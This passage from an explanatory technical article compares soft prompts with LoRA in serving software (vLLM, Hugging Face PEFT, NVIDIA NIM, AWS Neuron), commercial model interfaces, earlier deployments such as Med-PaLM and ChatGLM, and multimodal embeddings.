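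LoRA creates much the same problems. Its weight changes alter the keys and values too, so two requests with different LoRAs can't share a cache even if their text is identical. The server must also match each LoRA to its requests and manage the memory. The two methods differed more in the software they needed. Parekh built a separate module for soft prompts because they run so differently from LoRA, and he changed the attention code for the Bloom, Llama and Mistral model families.

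Developers have to keep a separate module working as the rest of the program changes. That work began in version 0.5.2 itself, when other contributors had to fix the code for Google's TPU chips and Amazon's Neuron chips so that it worked with the new feature.

vLLM 0.9.2 still included the module, but the developers removed it in version 0.10.0 in July 2025, about a year after adding it. They were replacing vLLM's original engine, the central part that schedules and runs requests, and had begun to delete its code. In the same clean-up they removed support for several kinds of hardware, a version of LoRA for long inputs, and the old code for speculative decoding, a method of speeding up text generation.

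The removal doesn't prove that nobody used soft prompts. The developers also removed the old code for speculative decoding, but they kept the technique, which had its own code in the new engine. Nobody had added stored soft prompts to the new engine by the time the old module was removed, however, which suggests that they were a low priority for the project's contributors. The removal also can't explain IBM's decision to deprecate prompt tuning, which IBM announced a month before version 0.10.0 came out. IBM could have known about the planned removal, but neither its announcements nor Parekh's account mentions a connection.

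Current versions of vLLM still support LoRA. A client can request a LoRA by name, as if it were a separate model, and the server can process that request alongside requests for the base model and other LoRAs. An operator can also load new LoRAs while the server is running.

A developer can still use a soft prompt with vLLM by sending its vectors as raw embeddings, the type of input involved in the security flaws of 2025 and 2026. The operator has to enable this when starting the server. vLLM now accepts these vectors inside chat messages, including the system message, and lets the developer put ordinary text before or after them. The server adds the markers that separate the system's text from the user's. With the older, non-chat interface, the developer has to add these markers to the text and embed the whole conversation before sending it.

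Sending raw vectors is less convenient than choosing a stored prompt by name. In the text encoding that vLLM requires, the 100-vector prompt from the cost example takes up about 1.1 MB, more than a hundred times the size of the system prompt it replaces. The extra size could matter to an application that sends every request over the internet, though it matters little within a data centre. Developers also can't send a trained prefix this way, because the method accepts vectors only at the input layer.

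### Support in Hugging Face's libraries

Many developers first load an open model with Hugging Face's Transformers library. Hugging Face also maintains PEFT, a separate library that implements LoRA, soft prompts and dozens of other lightweight methods. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, developers can add, train and switch most of these methods directly in Transformers, but must use PEFT itself for prompt tuning and prefix tuning. Transformers can also replace one LoRA with another in a running model without allocating new memory, but it supports this only for LoRA.

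According to a comment in Hugging Face's source code (2023), soft prompts are out of scope because they are "not 'injectable' into a torch module", meaning one of the building blocks of a model. The library can add a LoRA by replacing individual layers, and the rest of the model runs as before. A soft prompt lengthens the input instead of changing any layers, so the software around the model has to account for the extra positions.

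This is an inconvenience more than a barrier, since PEFT is free and the developer needs only a few more lines of code. The gap is wider when the developer moves from training to serving:

| Software | LoRA | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | Loads directly | Needs PEFT |
| vLLM 0.5.2 to 0.9.2 | Stored on the server, chosen by name | Stored on the server, chosen by name |
| Current vLLM | Stored on the server, chosen by name | Raw vectors sent with the request |
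| watsonx.ai since late 2025 | Available | Removed |

Other alternatives to LoRA also lack support in serving software, and Hugging Face has added a way to convert some of them into LoRA files. In a test with an image generator, a converted file performed almost the same as the original, with similarity scores of 0.694 and 0.702. Soft prompts can't be converted this way because they contain no weight changes for a LoRA to approximate. A developer would have to train a new LoRA to imitate the soft prompt's effect.

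Hugging Face suggests that LoRA's popularity may be self-reinforcing, because it has the most tutorials, the most examples and the best support in other software. The vLLM case is consistent with this, since someone who trains a LoRA can serve it immediately, which gives other developers a reason to choose LoRA and software projects a reason to keep supporting it. However, prefix tuning and prompt tuning both came out before LoRA, so LoRA must have gained its lead through something other than an early start, such as better results or the option of merging it into the weights. Hugging Face's guide to PEFT also recommends trying written prompts before training anything.

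### What commercial interfaces accept

Developers who use closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can't supply trained vectors through the standard message format. A standard request contains text, and often images or other files, which the provider's software converts into vectors on its own servers. Without access to the model's weights, developers also can't compute the gradients needed to train soft prompts.

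Some providers let customers adapt a closed model by uploading examples. The provider runs the training and gives the customer a model name to use in requests. Such a service could use full fine-tuning, LoRA or a soft prompt, and the customer might not be able to tell which. IBM's version of prompt tuning worked much like this. A provider can therefore use soft prompts even when its closed interface prevents customers from supplying their own.

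Any of the largest AI companies could put a few trained vectors in front of every request to improve safety or style, and nothing in the public interface would reveal it. Anthropic and xAI have published system prompts, which show that they use written instructions but don't rule out additional vectors.

Some software for companies that run their own models accepts embeddings, though mainly for purposes other than soft prompts. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes this option in NIM, its packaged software for serving models. The listed uses are privacy, specialised embedding models, caching, more advanced prompt engineering and systems with several stages. In the privacy example, an intermediate server converts the user's text into vectors before it reaches the model. A developer could send a soft prompt in the same way, but NVIDIA doesn't list stored task prompts as a separate use. The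 option works only when NIM runs on vLLM, one of the three serving programs it supports.

AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* recommends the corresponding feature on Amazon's chips when another system, such as an image encoder or a retrieval pipeline, has already produced the vectors. Several kinds of application need to input raw embeddings, whereas the module that vLLM deleted served only one. vLLM's continued support for raw embeddings is therefore poor evidence of demand for soft prompts.

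### Earlier uses

A few well-known systems used soft prompts before 2024. Google's Med-PaLM, a medical research model, combined a soft prompt with a written one. For its successor, Med-PaLM 2, Google fine-tuned the weights. ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese open model from 2023, came with code for P-tuning v2, which let people adapt it on a single consumer graphics card. The training code for a later version, ChatGLM3, also offered LoRA and full fine-tuning.

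NVIDIA's NeMo, a toolkit for training models, supported prompt tuning and P-tuning. NovelAI, a service for writing fiction, let subscribers train small modules on texts of their choice to steer the model towards a style or setting. Soft prompts were therefore practical enough for companies to offer to customers, but these examples don't show how many customers trained one, or whether customers stopped because of poor results, a change of model or an easier alternative.

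The strongest claim of wider use comes from research on personalisation. Zhao and colleagues, who converted thousands of users' soft prompts from one model to another, write that personalisation of language models "often relies on user-specific soft prompts". Three of the eight researchers work at Huawei, so the company is evidently interested in the method. But the researchers tested it on existing datasets and did not report on a running service. Recommendation systems could also plausibly use soft prompts without outsiders noticing, because a company can store one vector per customer internally and has no reason to publish them.

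### Continuous vectors in everyday use

Language models process vectors from outside their vocabulary all the time, because this is how many of them handle images and sound. An image encoder, a separate neural network, first turns a picture into a list of vectors. A small connecting network then gives these vectors the same length as the language model's token embeddings. The software inserts them into the text at the place where the image belongs, so the model receives the matrix

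$$[\,E_{\text{before}};\; g(I);\; E_{\text{after}}\,],$$

where $E_{\text{before}}$ and $E_{\text{after}}$ are the embeddings of the surrounding text, $I$ is the image, and $g$ stands for the encoder and the connecting network. For example, an encoder that divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into squares of 14 by 14 pixels produces $24 \times 24 = 576$ vectors.

vLLM accepts precomputed embeddings for images, audio and video as well as text, so the server doesn't have to run the encoder again if another machine has already done so. The language model handles these vectors much like a soft prompt.

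The difference lies in where the vectors come from and what they are for:

| | Stored task prompt | Image or audio embeddings | Cartridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the vectors | Gradient descent on examples of a task | An encoder that processes the current file | Gradient descent on conversations about one document |
| Same for every request | Yes | No | Yes, for questions about that document |
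| Purpose | Tell the model what to do | Give the model something to work on | Replace a long text |
| Who usually does the training | The application's developer | The model's provider | The application's developer |
| When the language model changes | Retrain each prompt | The provider adapts the encoder or connecting network once | Retrain each cartridge |

An image encoder handles any new picture without further training, and its provider can spread the cost of building it over all the model's users. A soft prompt serves one task on one model, so its developer has to recover the whole cost from that task. Users also can't replace a photograph with typed text, whereas a developer can usually write a system prompt instead of training a soft prompt.

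If a server accepts images but not vectors, developers can instead use the trained pictures that Chudoba and colleagues proposed. This requires no special support for soft prompts, but the developer still needs the model's weights to train the picture.

Other recent work uses trained vectors for tasks where written instructions work less well. For example, *PromptEmbedder* and the work by Zhao and others on text encoders use them to embed whole texts for search. The soft prompt becomes a permanent part of an encoder that many applications can share. It doesn't have to contain a company's changing rules, and nobody has to converse with the model while the prompt is in place.

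In 2026, researchers also trained prefixes to make a model try a wider range of solutions during reinforcement learning. A model that always makes the same attempt can't learn which alternatives would have scored better. This kind of prefix is used to improve the model during training, and the finished product could run on an ordinary system prompt.
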